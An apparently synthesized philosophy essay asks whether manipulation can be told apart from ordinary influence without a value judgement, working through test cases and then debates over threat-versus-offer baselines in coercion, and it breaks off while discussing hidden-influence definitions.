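# Can manipulation be told apart from ordinary influence without a value judgement?

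## The question, the terms and five test cases

Manipulation is a kind of influence that people commonly distinguish from honest persuasion and from threats and force. Almost everyone can give examples, but no definition is generally accepted. Suppose a man is thinking of buying a car. A friend advises against it. An advertisement suggests that the car will make him young again. His daughter, who wants the car, makes him feel that he will be a disappointing father if he doesn't buy it. Each of these may change his mind by causing something to happen in it. Most people would call the daughter's tactic manipulative, some would say the same of the advertisement, and hardly anyone would say it of the friend's advice.

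The fact that makes the difference may be about the method, the aim, or the state in which the influence leaves him. Or there may be no such fact, and calling the daughter manipulative already means judging that she should have gone about it another way. Philosophers disagree about which of these is right. The disagreement matters somewhat in practice, because regulators, medical ethicists and spouses all use the word against people who reject the charge.

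Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, dates the first recorded English use of "manipulation" for the psychological handling of people to 1828, and the first philosophical papers on its meaning to the 1970s. The literature stayed small until this century but has grown quickly since. The editorial for the Journal of Practical Ethics' *Manipulation* debate notes that two book-length accounts came out within months of each other.

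### Influence, persuasion and coercion

Influence covers every way in which one party, the influencer, changes the choice, belief or feeling of another, the target. In *Manipulation in Politics*, the philosopher Robert Noggle (2021) starts from the political scientist Robert Dahl's 1957 definition of power: A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do what B would otherwise not do. Force, threats, tricks and good arguments all meet this definition. It contains no value judgement, but it doesn't help with the man and the car because it covers both the friend's advice and the daughter's reproach.

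Coercion and rational persuasion are easier to illustrate than manipulation. In *Manipulation*, Todd (2013) describes two people who try to get money from a woman named Valerie. Cody threatens to kill her if she doesn't hand it over. Rick, who works for a charity, points out the moral reasons for helping people in need. Neither man manipulates her. Cody uses coercion, which means getting someone to act by force or by threatening them with what will happen if they don't. Rick uses rational persuasion, which means giving someone reasons or evidence to assess.

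Manipulation is usually defined as influence that is neither coercion nor persuasion. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, object that this definition requires clear accounts of coercion and persuasion, which philosophers lack. The definition is also too broad, because it includes smiling at a shop clerk, which is neither a threat nor an argument. It is therefore safest to start by using "manipulation" as a name for the disputed class, without assuming that everything in it is wrong.

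Some uses of the word "manipulation" belong to other debates. A pilot manipulates the controls of a plane. Writers on free will imagine neuroscientists who install desires by remote control, which is far from everyday cases such as a child's nagging. What Noggle calls situational manipulation is harder to set aside. In an example from Joel Rudinow, a psychiatric clinic turns a man away, so he climbs a water tower and convinces the police that he is suicidal. They bring him back and the clinic admits him. He has tricked the police, but the clinic's admitting officer, who had heard the plan from the man, believes nothing false and simply has no option left. Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, excludes cases like the officer's. He compares them to herding cattle, whereas manipulation proper is more like driving a car.

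### Two questions and three grades of definition

Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026) separates the question of which influences are manipulative (the identification question) from the question of when and why manipulation is wrong (the evaluation question).

Suppose an interrogator plays on the feelings of a captured terrorist to find out where she has hidden a bomb. One observer says that manipulation is always wrong, even here. Another calls it pro tanto wrong, meaning that the manipulation counts against the act, but thinks the lives saved outweigh this. A third sees nothing wrong with it, given what the terrorist is trying to do. All three agree that the interrogator manipulated her. This is some evidence that people can call an act manipulation without judging it wrong. The evidence is weak, because the word might still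 express a negative judgement that other considerations can outweigh.

The two answers do constrain each other. Anyone who defines manipulation as all influence other than coercion and rational persuasion, and also says it is always wrong, must conclude that rational persuasion is the only legitimate way to influence another person, which few people would accept.

Evaluation needs values on anyone's account. Whether identification needs them too is the open matter, and definitions come in three grades in this respect.

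One can apply a *value-free* definition without judging what is good, right, reasonable or owed. In 2019, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum proposed an influential one, which defines manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that its targets are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. Whether the father noticed what his daughter was doing is a psychological question. People may disagree about what counts as "easily", but an agreed threshold would settle that.

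A *norm-based* definition uses standards of good belief, feeling or reasoning but does not say that the act is morally wrong. In his 1996 paper, Noggle proposes that to manipulate someone is to try to make their beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that govern them. A belief should be true, and the believer should attend to it only if it is relevant. A desire should follow what the person thinks she has most reason to do. Anger should fit what happened. These ideals are norms, but holding a false belief wrongs nobody, and Jongepier and Klenk point out that the norms in such a definition may concern knowledge or practical sense rather than morals. The dispute depends partly on whether such norms are still value judgements.

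A *moralized* definition counts influence as manipulation only if it is morally wrong or violates a right or duty. The simplest example is "wrongful influence other than coercion". Allen Wood, who opposes such definitions, compares them to defining murder as wrongful homicide. On that definition, nobody can first establish that a killing was murder and then ask whether it was wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few philosophers favor such a simple definition. A related but subtler view treats manipulation as a thick concept, one that, like cruelty, seems to describe and evaluate at once.

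Philosophers have filled in these grades with different accounts of manipulation. Some define it by how it works, as influence that is hidden, bypasses reasoning or exerts pressure. Others define it by the faulty beliefs, feelings and reasons it produces, or by the influencer's aim or lack of care. AI researchers have tried to define the distinction formally. Some writers hold that a moral judgement is part of the word's meaning, while others hold that manipulation can't be defined or doesn't need to be.

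### Why anyone wants a value-free definition

People with different values accuse one another of manipulation, or of having fallen for it. In *Phishing for Phools* (2015), the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller call a range of sales practices manipulative. Sarah Skwire, in a comment discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, replied that they infer manipulation from choices they themselves find irrational, and that this shows contempt for poorer people's decisions. She may be unfair to them, but if "manipulated" means "brought to choose badly", anyone confident about what a good choice looks like can discount other people's choices as not really theirs. A definition in terms of facts would give both sides something to check.

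Defining manipulation as wrong also risks a circular argument. Jongepier and Klenk, following Wood, note that "they are manipulative" sounds like an informative answer when someone asks what is wrong with social media, but that it loses much of its force if being wrong is part of what "manipulative" means. A critic would first have to show on other grounds that the influence was wrong, and calling it manipulative would then add only a description of how the wrong came about.

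The third reason concerns rules. Noggle argues that it makes little sense to forbid people to manipulate if they cannot tell when they are doing it. Partly for this reason, he ties his definition to what the influencer herself takes the ideal to be. She can consult her own opinion, but a regulator cannot, and Noggle concedes that outsiders will seldom know enough about an influencer's beliefs to blame or punish her fairly. A rule based on a definition of manipulation can therefore be very hard to enforce even if the definition avoids moral verdicts entirely.

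None of this is evidence that a value-free definition exists. "Manipulation" sounds bad in a way that "influence" doesn't. According to Noggle, theorists must either treat this disapproval as something a good account has to explain, as Marcia Baron does, or use the word for a phenomenon whose morality they then examine separately, as Wood does.

A successful definition has to cover the clear cases of manipulation and leave out innocent influence. It must not rest on the verdict it is meant to support. People who disagree about morals should be able to apply it and get the same answer.

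A definition can also be circular without using any moral word. Cohen imagines David telling Dina, truthfully, that a party will be good for her career, while hoping that she will bring a friend he is pursuing. Cohen thinks this is manipulation if David sought Dina out knowing that she is interested in him, but not if she asked for his opinion. The definition he is criticizing, by Moti Gorin, lists several possible tests but doesn't indicate that it matters who started the conversation. To pick the right test, a reader must already be able to recognize manipulation.

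Requiring a definition to leave out innocent cases also risks bringing in a value judgement. As Todd states the assumption, a definition should not include ways of influencing people that "we rightly regard to be morally unproblematic". "Rightly" and "unproblematic" are value words, so testing a definition this way involves a moral judgement before anyone applies it. A defender of the definition can reasonably reply that people first identified poisons by the harm they did, and chemists later described them without mentioning harm. She could also sort the cases by what competent speakers would say, which is an empirical matter. But then the choice of speakers matters, and Jongepier and Klenk warn that the intuitions in the literature may be peculiar to philosophers from rich Western societies.

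### Five test cases

**Iago and Othello.** Shakespeare's Iago convinces Othello that his wife Desdemona has been unfaithful. On Noggle's reading, he does this without lying outright. He insinuates, uses a handkerchief that turns up in another man's possession, and stokes Othello's jealousy until Othello kills her. Any adequate definition must count this as manipulation. But Othello does not see what Iago is doing, believes falsehoods, feels unwarranted rage and destroys his own life, and we cannot tell from this case which of these makes it manipulation.

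**The obvious guilt trip.** Suppose the father in the car story sees what his daughter is after. Jongepier and Klenk report Anne Barnhill's observation that people can be fully aware of a guilt trip and still feel the guilt and act on it. The hidden-influence definition leaves this case out, unless its defenders reclassify the guilt trip as coercion. On Noggle's definition, the answer depends on whether the daughter is trying to make her father feel guiltier than she thinks he should. On a moralized definition, it depends on whether she wrongs him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that if the target is determined to do something seriously immoral, making him feel guilty about it is perhaps not manipulative. If the father had spent his daughter's college savings on himself, the same sighs might count as a fair reproach.

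**The surgeon.** A surgeon who wants a patient to have an operation says that 90% of patients survive it. She could have given the same information by saying that 10% die. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose the operation when they hear the survival figure. Psychologists call this a framing effect. The surgeon's choice of words is also a nudge, a term Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein introduced for subtle, non-coercive influences that someone adds on purpose to get people to choose better. Another nudge is putting the healthier food at eye level in a cafeteria.

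Some defenders argue that nudges cannot be manipulation because some frame is unavoidable. The surgeon must give one figure or the other, and if she gives both, one has to come first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with the example of a crowded subway car. Jones is bound to bump into people, and he takes the opportunity to bump a rival for the same job out of the door just as it closes. The fact that some bumping was inevitable does not excuse this bump. The analogy defeats the argument from unavoidability, but it does not settle whether nudges are manipulative, because it concerns whether an influence is legitimate. Jones also means harm, whereas the surgeon means well. Writers debating whether nudges are manipulative have concentrated on the psychological mechanisms that nudges use, but they do not agree on which of them count as manipulative. Some accept that certain nudges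 manipulate and defend them anyway.

**Dressing up for an interview.** A candidate wears a good suit, hoping it will sway the interviewers, though it tells them almost nothing about what he is usually like. Cohen says we would normally call this dressing appropriately, and uses it against the idea that all influence which bypasses reason is manipulation. Yet a few pages earlier he lists choosing clothes to impress potential collaborators among a morning's manipulations, so the case is less settled than its usual use as an innocent example suggests. Todd, discussing cologne on a date, offers two explanations of why such things seem harmless. One rests on a fact about the wearer, that he is not exploiting any special knowledge of the target. The other starts from a social fact, that both parties know and accept the rules of dating, and concludes that the person who is swayed has no right to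 complain.

**The friend with a fact.** A woman is about to sign a lease when a friend tells her that the owner will demolish the building in the spring. The information is true and relevant, and she decides not to sign. By Dahl's measure, the friend has exercised as much power over her as a blackmailer could. Noggle would call it counsel, and a definition of manipulation that includes it is wrong. But the case must also specify the friend's motives. In an example Cohen takes from Gorin, James gives his devout cousin Jacques the strongest available arguments against the existence of God. James hopes to inherit, and he knows that Jacques sees no reason to live if God does not exist. Jacques weighs the arguments carefully, accepts them and kills himself. Gorin and Cohen both count this as manipulation, although nothing interferes with Jacques's reasoning. If they are right, giving someone good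 reasons can still be manipulative, so the friend in the test case must have nothing to gain from her turning down the lease.

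## Coercion: does telling a threat from an offer require a moral standard?

If manipulation is influence that is neither coercion nor rational persuasion, anyone who wants to define it without value judgements first needs a value-free account of coercion. Philosophers have argued for more than fifty years about whether facts alone can distinguish a robber's threat from a shopkeeper's offer, since in both cases people must hand over money to get what they want. Coercion still looks like the easier case, because what a robber with a gun is doing is plain to the victim and to any witness.

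### Nozick's conditions

Robert Nozick began the modern debate with an essay in 1969. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, an entry by the philosopher Scott Anderson, simplifies his analysis to six conditions. An influencer coerces a target if and only if:

1. he wants to stop her from doing some action A;
2. he tells her something;
3. what he tells her implies that if she does A, he will bring about a consequence that makes A less attractive to her than not doing A;
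4. she finds this credible;
5. she does not do A;
6. she refrains partly to make the consequence less likely.

The robber who says "your money or your life" meets all six conditions, where action A is the victim keeping the money. The conditions cover only what the two people say, want, believe and do, and contain no moral words. Under the fifth condition, a robber whose victim refuses to pay has only attempted coercion. Some philosophers reject that condition, but their disagreement doesn't affect the question about values.

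The list also fits people who coerce nobody. Anderson's *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* (2008) describes the owner of a first edition of Mill's *On Liberty*, who asks an enormous price because he knows a collector's life will be incomplete without it. He wants the collector to part with his money, and he makes keeping it less attractive by saying he won't sell the book otherwise. The collector believes him and pays. The collector may resent the price, but the owner has only driven a hard bargain.

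Threats and offers have the same logical form, because each makes something the influencer will do depend on what the target does. They can even use the same words. A pharmaceutical company with the only cure for a fatal disease could truthfully say "your money or your life", and this might be an offer to save someone rather than a threat.

Nozick therefore needs a baseline to compare the proposal with, which he describes as the "normal or natural or expected course of events". A threat makes the target worse off than this baseline, and an offer does not.

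The test compares the outcome that the target likes less with the baseline. The robber's victim likes being shot less than paying, and people are not normally shot for keeping their wallets, so the robber is making a threat. A travel agent's customer who declines to pay gets no holiday, which is how things stood before, so the agent is making an offer. The same rule applies to mixed proposals, such as "I'll pay you if you do it and hit you if you don't". The worse outcome is a blow that the target would not otherwise have received, so the proposal counts as a threat despite the money.

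### The slave case

"Normal" and "expected" can each refer to what is likely to happen or to what ought to happen. We expect the sun to rise in the first sense, and we expect people to keep their promises in the second, even when we know they won't. Nozick recognized this ambiguity and gave an example in which what is likely differs from what ought to happen. A slave owner beats his slave every day. One evening he proposes to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does a certain task.

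Suppose the slave values a beating at −10, the task at −3, and a day with neither at 0. He gets −3 if he does the task and −10 if he refuses. The figure to compare is −10, since that is the outcome he likes less.

A predictive baseline is what would have happened without the proposal. The owner would have beaten the slave anyway, so the baseline is −10. Refusing leaves the slave at that baseline and doing the task leaves him 7 better off, so by this standard the owner has made him an offer.

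A moral baseline is how the owner ought to treat the slave. Nobody may beat a man for no reason, so the baseline is at least 0. Refusing leaves the slave at least 10 below it, and even obeying leaves him at least 3 below, so the owner has threatened him.

The two calculations differ only in the figure used for comparison. The owner's words and intentions are the same in both, and so are the slave's feelings. His best choice in both is to do the task, since −3 is better than −10.

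Most people think the owner coerces the slave, which counts against the predictive baseline. Oddly, that baseline also implies that an owner who had never beaten anyone would be making a threat if he said "do this or I'll beat you", but could turn the same words into an offer by first beating the slave every day for a year. A defender might date the baseline from before the first beating. That gives the right answer, but the predictions alone give no reason to choose that date, and we choose it because we think the beatings should not count in the owner's favour.

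The moral baseline can also take more than one value. The owner owes the slave his freedom as well as a day without a beating, and freedom might be worth +20. In this case, a higher baseline only makes the threat look worse. In other cases, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, different moral standards and different ways of predicting can give different answers about whether a proposal is a threat or an offer.

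When the predicted and moral courses differ, Nozick uses whichever the target prefers as the baseline. The slave prefers the moral course (0) to the predicted one (−10), so that is the baseline, and the owner is threatening him.

In Nozick's other example, the results of the two baselines are reversed. A drug dealer tells a regular customer, an addict, that he will stop selling to him unless the addict beats somebody up. The dealer has no duty to supply illegal drugs, so on a moral baseline the addict would go without, and the proposal is an offer. On the predictive baseline the addict would have bought his usual supply, so the proposal is a threat. The addict prefers his usual supply, so under Nozick's rule the proposal is again a threat.

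The rule deals neatly with two opposing cases, but it does not remove the moral judgement. The slave's preference is a psychological fact that determines which of two candidates to use, but someone must first work out one of those candidates by asking how the owner ought to behave.

### The case for a moral baseline

Garnett (2018), in *Coercion*, sets out two cases from the philosopher Alan Wertheimer that clearly illustrate the argument for a moral baseline. In both, a man urgently needs medicine and pays a pharmacist $50 to get it. In the first, a private pharmacist makes it up for him, and $50 is a fair price that he can easily afford. In the second, the pharmacist works for a public service that requires her to dispense the medicine free, but she demands $50 for herself before she will hand it over.

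In both versions, the man can pay $50 or go without the medicine, and the pharmacist holds on to it until he pays. Yet only the second man could reasonably demand his $50 back on the ground that the pharmacist had coerced him, because he already had a right to the medicine.

Garnett grants that the cases also differ in a non-moral fact, because the state pays one pharmacist and not the other. He thinks a patient enough search will find some non-moral difference between any two cases that differ morally. But he argues that public funding matters here only because it gives the customer a claim to the medicine.

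Wertheimer builds these judgements into a two-part test. The first part, about the proposal, is whether the influencer says that if the target refuses, he will make her worse off than she ought to be. This often depends on whether he proposes to violate her rights. The second part, about the choice, is whether she has any reasonable alternative to giving in. It is needed because a threat can be wrong but trivial. What counts as reasonable also depends on the demand. The threat of a beating may leave someone no reasonable choice but to sign a contract, yet may not excuse her for committing murder to avoid it.

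In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, a man in a boat could rescue a drowning swimmer easily and without risk, but he demands an enormous sum to do it. She has no reasonable alternative, so whether he coerces her depends on the first part. If he has a duty to rescue her, he is threatening to leave her worse off than she ought to be, and he coerces her. If he has no such duty, he is making her an offer, however disgusting.

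With a predictive baseline, the answer depends on the man's reputation. If he is known for his kindness, the swimmer could have expected a free rescue, so his demand is a threat. If he is known to be callous, she could have expected no help, so he is making an offer. A bad reputation would then protect him from the charge of coercion, just as the slave owner's habit did. It seems better to ask whether he owes her the rescue.

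Joel Feinberg's lecherous millionaire is a harder case. A child is gravely ill and her mother cannot pay for surgery. A millionaire will pay if the mother becomes his mistress. She may feel that she has no choice, and Feinberg thinks the millionaire coerces her. On Wertheimer's test he does not, provided he has no duty to pay for the surgery, because if she refuses, she and her child will be no worse off than if he had met his obligations to them.

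A defender of the moral baseline can accept this and still object that the millionaire exploits a desperate woman, which is a different wrong from coercion. The defender can add that the same proposal would plainly be a threat if the man ran a public hospital that owed the child the operation. Although the difference would hardly matter to the mother, I find the contrast persuasive about how to use the word "threat".

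Other philosophers tie coercion to morality in different ways. Joseph Raz also uses a moralized baseline. Cheyney Ryan builds the violation of a right or obligation into the concept of coercion, so that nothing morally innocent can be coercive. Mitchell Berman uses no baseline and holds that if it would be wrong to carry out a threat, it is wrong to use that threat to coerce someone.

These views all fit the usual reasons for calling something coercion. People want to know whether the influencer did wrong, whether the target is to blame for what she did, and whether anyone may hold her to what she promised. If the answers depend on rights, it makes sense for the definition to depend on them too.

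### The prisoner's complaint

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that accounts of freedom that depend on rights get imprisonment wrong. Suppose a court has justly convicted a murderer and the state locks him in a cell. He has no right to leave, so if forcing someone means violating his rights, nobody is forcing him to stay. But it seems absurd to say that a man behind a locked door is free to go, or that we can't tell whether he is until we have reviewed his trial.

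Wertheimer could reply that his test applies to proposals, whereas a cell confines people physically. That reply doesn't cover Garnett's example of a habitual drunk driver who stops because the government has passed a law with a fair penalty, since this law is a proposal and works by fear. The driver has no right to escape a fair penalty, so on a moralized account the law does not coerce him either. Yet a fair criminal law is a standard example of coercion, and most people think that states coerce criminals and are right to do so.

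Moralizers can respond by distinguishing rights that hold so far as they go from rights that still hold when everything has been considered. The driver has a right of the weaker sort to do as he pleases, so the law is coercive "so far as that goes". Garnett explains why moralizers cannot rest their whole theory on these weaker rights. If I threaten to keep you out of my walled garden unless you sign a contract, I restrict your movement, but the contract is still valid. Weaker rights can therefore explain why every fair law is coercive, but not why coercion cancels promises.

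The other reply is that the driver and the prisoner are coerced only in some morally uninteresting sense. Berman holds that claims of coercion matter morally only for settling wrongdoing and responsibility. But Jeremy Bentham thought that every law was an evil to the extent that it coerced people, because not doing what they wanted caused them pain, and that a good law had to do enough good to make up for this. One can disagree with Bentham about the pain and still think that a government needs a reason for each new penalty, which makes no sense if just laws coerce nobody.

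Blackmail raises a similar difficulty. A man may have every right to reveal a woman's affair, yet he seems to coerce her into paying for his silence. If so, we can't explain the coercion by saying that revealing the affair would be wrong or would violate her rights. Stephen White suggests that the blackmailer unfairly makes the target responsible for whether he carries out his threat. This would also explain emotional blackmail, such as "if you leave, I'll hurt myself". White's explanation may well be right, but it needs a judgement about which burdens are fair, so it replaces one moral standard with another.

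Another objection is that people can recognise coercion before they judge whether it is justified. Someone who sees police officers drag a protester off a road can tell that they are coercing him before she knows whether the arrest is lawful. If she had to know that first, she could never use the coercion as a reason to ask the officers to justify their actions. Wood's complaint about defining manipulation as wrongful influence also applies here.

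### Baselines without morals

If a moral baseline gives the wrong answer about prisoners and a prediction gives the wrong answer about slaves, perhaps some other fact can better distinguish threats from offers.

Michael Gorr starts from Nozick's appeal to preference. He asks why the target's preference should matter when the predicted and moral baselines differ but not when they agree, and he would use it in every case. This works for the slave, who would rather not be beaten, but works badly for an idle employee who would like to draw his salary without doing anything. "Work or you're fired" makes the employee worse off than in the situation he prefers, so by this test his employer threatens him. By the same test, an electricity company that cuts off customers who do not pay is threatening them.

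Gorr tries to exclude such cases by restricting which preferences count. They must concern things the influencer might do, not things he might fail to do. Otherwise a shopkeeper would be threatening everyone he didn't give free goods to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that these restrictions are enough, and Gorr himself accepts the awkward result that if Jones strongly disapproves of Smith's television-watching and Smith offers to give it up for a fee, Smith's proposal is coercive. Most people would say Jones should mind his own business, which is a judgement about what Smith owes him.

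Another possibility is to compare the proposal with how the target would have fared without the influencer. The owner's proposal is then a threat, because the slave would get 0 without him. The man in the boat makes the swimmer an offer, since she would drown if he weren't there. This comparison looks purely factual, and it doesn't let the owner's habits turn his threat into an offer.

Whether the corrupt pharmacist's demand for $50 is a threat or an offer depends on what we imagine in her place. If the counter would be empty, the customer would get no medicine, and her demand is an offer. If an honest pharmacist would be there, he would get it free, and her demand is a threat. If we try to predict whom the health service would have hired, and the answer is another crook, her demand counts as an offer again. (Similarly, the slave might have had another owner.) The natural correction is to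 imagine someone who does the job properly. Formal definitions of manipulation face the same problem when they compare what a person now thinks with what they would have thought otherwise.

David Zimmerman subtracts only the influencer's active interference. Suppose a destitute man on an island accepts work for a pittance because he would starve without it. If the employer merely found him there, the proposal improves his situation and isn't coercive. But if the employer has been stopping people from building boats, Zimmerman compares the job with the life the man could have had on the mainland. The job is worse, so Zimmerman calls the offer coercive.

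His account handles most of the cases so far well. The owner coerces the slave because he actively makes the slave's life worse. The man in the boat did not put the swimmer in the water, and the millionaire did not make the child ill, so they exploit people without coercing them. The account also handles the law, because the government creates the penalty. Anderson objects in the encyclopedia that on the island the ban on boats is what coerces people, and whoever offers the job only profits from it. He also suspects that the disagreement is mostly verbal.

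A more serious problem, I think, is the word "interference". Both pharmacists keep the medicine behind a counter, and both would call the police if the customer climbed over it. If that is active interference, the honest private pharmacist coerces the customer. If it isn't, we need a reason, and the obvious one is that the medicine is hers to sell, which makes the theory depend on who owns what.

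Some philosophers give up baselines and look at the pressure on the target. Harry Frankfurt says that a coercive threat arouses a desire to avoid the penalty so strong that it moves the target to act regardless of what she wants or thinks reasonable. This condition is psychological and requires no moral judgement. But it is too strict, because people who are threatened often hand over their wallets after a sensible calculation. In the same essay, Frankfurt also describes coercion as exploiting the target's dependence on the coercer to meet a need. That would cover victims who calculate calmly, but "exploiting" is not obviously a morally neutral term.

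Feinberg requires only that the pressure be strong enough to make the choice unfree, and he suggests ways to add up the burden a threat puts on someone. His account explains why the lecherous millionaire seems coercive, since the mother is under as much pressure as a robber's victim. It also implies that a wildly tempting offer can coerce, and so can a threat to pat someone on the back if he is terrified of it. Feinberg can accept these results, because they follow from facts about the people concerned. But they make his sense of "coercion" unsuitable for some of the purposes many people have for the word, such as deciding when to cancel a contract, since a court will not usually cancel one because the price was irresistible.

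### Power in place of a baseline

Anderson thinks theorists should explain coercion by what the influencer can do. Most since Nozick have instead tried to explain it by the change in the target's situation, which is why they need a baseline. A man with a gun and a child with an obviously toy water pistol can make the same demand with the same sincere intentions, but only the man can coerce anyone.

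Anderson (2010) argues in *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion* that coercion is the use of power to determine what another person will do, or more often won't do, through constraints the coercer can enforce. The central examples are force, violence and threats of either. Killing, shackling or locking up a person prevents nearly everything they might want to do. Someone with that power can also use it selectively, by leaving open only the action he wants. This is how a robber makes handing over the money practically necessary.

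On this view, prison is a paradigm of coercion whether or not the court decided the case correctly. A law against murder is coercive even if it changes nobody's behaviour, because the state stands ready to enforce it. The slave case also becomes simple, because we only need to know that the owner can beat the slave and uses this power to get his task done, not what would otherwise have happened the next day. The view can also accommodate a bluffer, with some effort. A robber with an imitation gun relies on the credibility of robbers with real ones, and Anderson compares him to a free rider on a common resource.

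For the swimmer and the millionaire, we have to know how the target came to be in danger. Anderson considers someone trapped in a deep hole with only one possible rescuer, who therefore has great power over him. Anderson says there is a large difference between finding a person in a hole, which may be exploitation, and digging the hole and pushing him in, which is coercion. By that reasoning, neither the man in the boat nor the millionaire coerces anyone.

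Anderson's account is the most promising of the non-moral accounts for clear cases, which it classifies correctly without judging whether the coercion is justified. It relies more on norms in borderline cases. Anderson excludes power that the target gave the coercer through her own fault, so blackmail over a secret crime may fall outside the definition, while blackmail over someone's ancestry fits it better. But "fault" is as much a normative term as a psychological one. The corrupt pharmacist is again a difficult case, because an official may personally coerce people if she uses her office for her own ends, but not if she keeps to her role. We can't tell which she is doing without knowing what the role permits.

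Anderson admits this last point and calls it a special case. In the 2008 paper he goes further and grants that there are reasons to doubt that a completely value-free account of coercion is possible. He argues that some accounts still need fewer contentious moral claims than others. This seems fair, since we don't need to settle the ethics of property to see that a man in handcuffs cannot leave.

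The power account also leaves out much of what people call coercion. A lover's ultimatum or a mother's tears involve no enforcement power in Anderson's central sense. If these are neither coercion nor rational persuasion, they become candidates for manipulation. Which cases might count as manipulation therefore depends on the theory of coercion, and a writer who leaves that theory unexamined has already made some choices about manipulation.

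### One word for two things

Garnett thinks that the moralizers and their opponents are each describing something real. One concept of coercion is of a type of wrong. We use it to judge who acted badly enough to need an excuse and whose promises do not bind, and Garnett accepts a moralized account of it. The other concept is of being subject to someone else's will, which is one way a life can go badly. A person can suffer this even if nobody has violated her rights.

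He gives three conditions for the second kind of coercion when it works by arranging a person's options. First, the target acts because she believes this is her only way to avoid something that would be bad for her beyond some threshold. Second, the influencer has intentionally brought this about, either by making the belief true or by getting her to hold it when it is false. Third, the influencer has some aim in doing so that is not among her reasons for acting.

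The third condition explains why kindness is not coercion. Suppose a woman is in terrible pain and a friend gives her the only painkiller available, wanting her to take it. She has no bearable alternative, and he has made taking the pill her way out. But he wants her to take it for the same reason she does. If the pill were a new drug and he also wanted to test it on her, she would be serving a purpose that was not hers.

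Garnett applies this to a man in extreme poverty who sells a kidney for $1,000, far below its market price, because he sees no other way to avoid starving. Garnett assumes that the buyer has not violated the man's rights, and the man is better off for selling. But he has to serve the buyer's purpose to stay alive, and in that sense the buyer coerces him. If the buyer paid a million dollars, the deal would be hard to call exploitative but would be just as coercive. The lecherous millionaire seems to coerce the mother in the same sense, and the man in the boat coerces the swimmer whether or not he owes her a rescue.

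In the opposite kind of case, a corrupt customs officer threatens to seize a rich traveller's necktie unless he pays $100. A new tie would cost $110, so he pays. The officer has wronged him and should return the money, but the traveller could easily have refused and was never under the officer's control. Garnett predicts that people will disagree about whether this is coercion, as they do about the kidney case, because only one of the two concepts applies.

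Garnett claims that the second concept needs no independent moral criteria, since what matters is how bad the target believes the alternatives to be. I think this is nearly right. What the target believes is a matter of fact, and someone who thinks a middle-class life unbearable can be coerced by a threat to reduce her to it. But we still need a threshold for how bad she must believe the alternatives to be. Garnett suggests using Raz's notion of personal needs, roughly what a person must have to go on with the life she has or has chosen, but then leaves readers free to set the threshold where they like. Two people who set it differently will classify some cases differently, and no further information about the target will settle their disagreement. They could agree on a threshold by convention, as with the word "easily" in the hidden-influence definition of manipulation, but others might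 still ask why they chose that one.

*Are Markets Coercive?*, a 2026 article in *Politics, Philosophy & Economics*, proposes keeping a single concept of coercion and moving the moral question out of it. The article takes up an argument made in 1923 by the legal theorist Robert Hale. Hale argued that property is coercive because a property right is a right to exclude others, backed by the state's force, and so restricts what they can do. He concluded that markets are coercive too, because they depend on property. Libertarians reply that voluntary exchange cannot be coercive because it violates nobody's rights.

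A post of the same title, by the same author, rejects both positions. The libertarian has removed the problem by definition and will convince only people who already accept his view of rights. Hale's argument counts too much as coercion. The right to one's own body is also a right to exclude, so by that argument a woman who keeps both her kidneys is coercing the patient who needs one. If coercion is everywhere, calling something coercive is no longer a criticism.

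The author identifies coercion without appealing to morality, then judges its moral significance by degrees. Markets coerce in a descriptive sense, because people with state backing restrict one another's options. This coercion matters more morally in a company town than in a competitive market with a decent safety net, where people have alternatives and their vital interests are safe.

On this approach both pharmacists coerce their customer, and the difference between them comes in only when we evaluate the coercion. This is consistent, and it answers the prisoner objection. But the descriptive definition is value-free because it leaves the distinction we were looking for to the evaluation. Dahl's definition of power had the same weakness, since it covered both the friend's advice and the daughter's reproach. The descriptive definition may also be too narrow. A reader commenting on the post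 points out that the article describes coercion as working through institutionally backed power, but a bandit on a mountain road coerces people without an institution behind him.

### What the facts leave open

Two people who agree on every fact about the slave can still disagree about whether his owner has threatened him or made him an offer. They know that refusing brings him a harm of 10 and obeying a harm of 3, but to classify the proposal they also need a baseline to compare these figures with. Once they agree on the baseline, they can classify the proposal by subtraction, and someone with quite different morals could check the result.

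Which baseline to use may depend on the purpose, and Wertheimer himself allows different baselines for different questions. An economist forecasting whether the slave will do the task can start from −10 and ignore what the owner owes him. A judge deciding whether the slave is bound by a promise he made to escape the beating needs to know that the owner had no right to beat him. The economist's baseline is factual, but it would be a bad reason to enforce the promise.

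The coercion debate shows that the facts settle whether a proposal is a threat or an offer only after someone has chosen a baseline, and that people tend to choose it on moral grounds when the question is about wrongdoing or responsibility. This does not prove that every baseline is moral. A definition of manipulation has the same problem if it asks whether the target ends up worse off, or chooses differently from how she otherwise would have. A definition by mechanism might avoid the problem, much as Anderson tries to avoid it by looking at the coercer's power. For example, we can ask whether the daughter hid what she was doing from her father without first deciding what he would or should have done about the car.

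## Value-free definitions by mechanism: hidden influence, bypassed reasoning, pressure

Under a definition by mechanism, influence is manipulation if it works on the target's mind in a certain way, and whether it does is a question for psychology. The main proposed mechanisms are concealment, bypassing the target's deliberation, stirring her feelings and pressuring her.

### Hidden influence

The political theorist Alan Ware proposed an early definition of manipulation as hidden influence in 1981. One of his conditions for A to manipulate B is that B does not know, or does not understand, how A is affecting his choices. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alan Strudler later argued that someone manipulates a person whenever they change her behaviour through a chain of events that works only because she is unaware of it.

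Most later writers discuss the version in Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019). They define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting "vulnerabilities", or weak points in how the person makes decisions. "Covertly" means, as before, that the target is unaware of the influence and could not easily discover it. Vulnerabilities include a particular person's fears and hopes, as well as mental shortcuts that nearly everyone uses, such as those behind framing effects.

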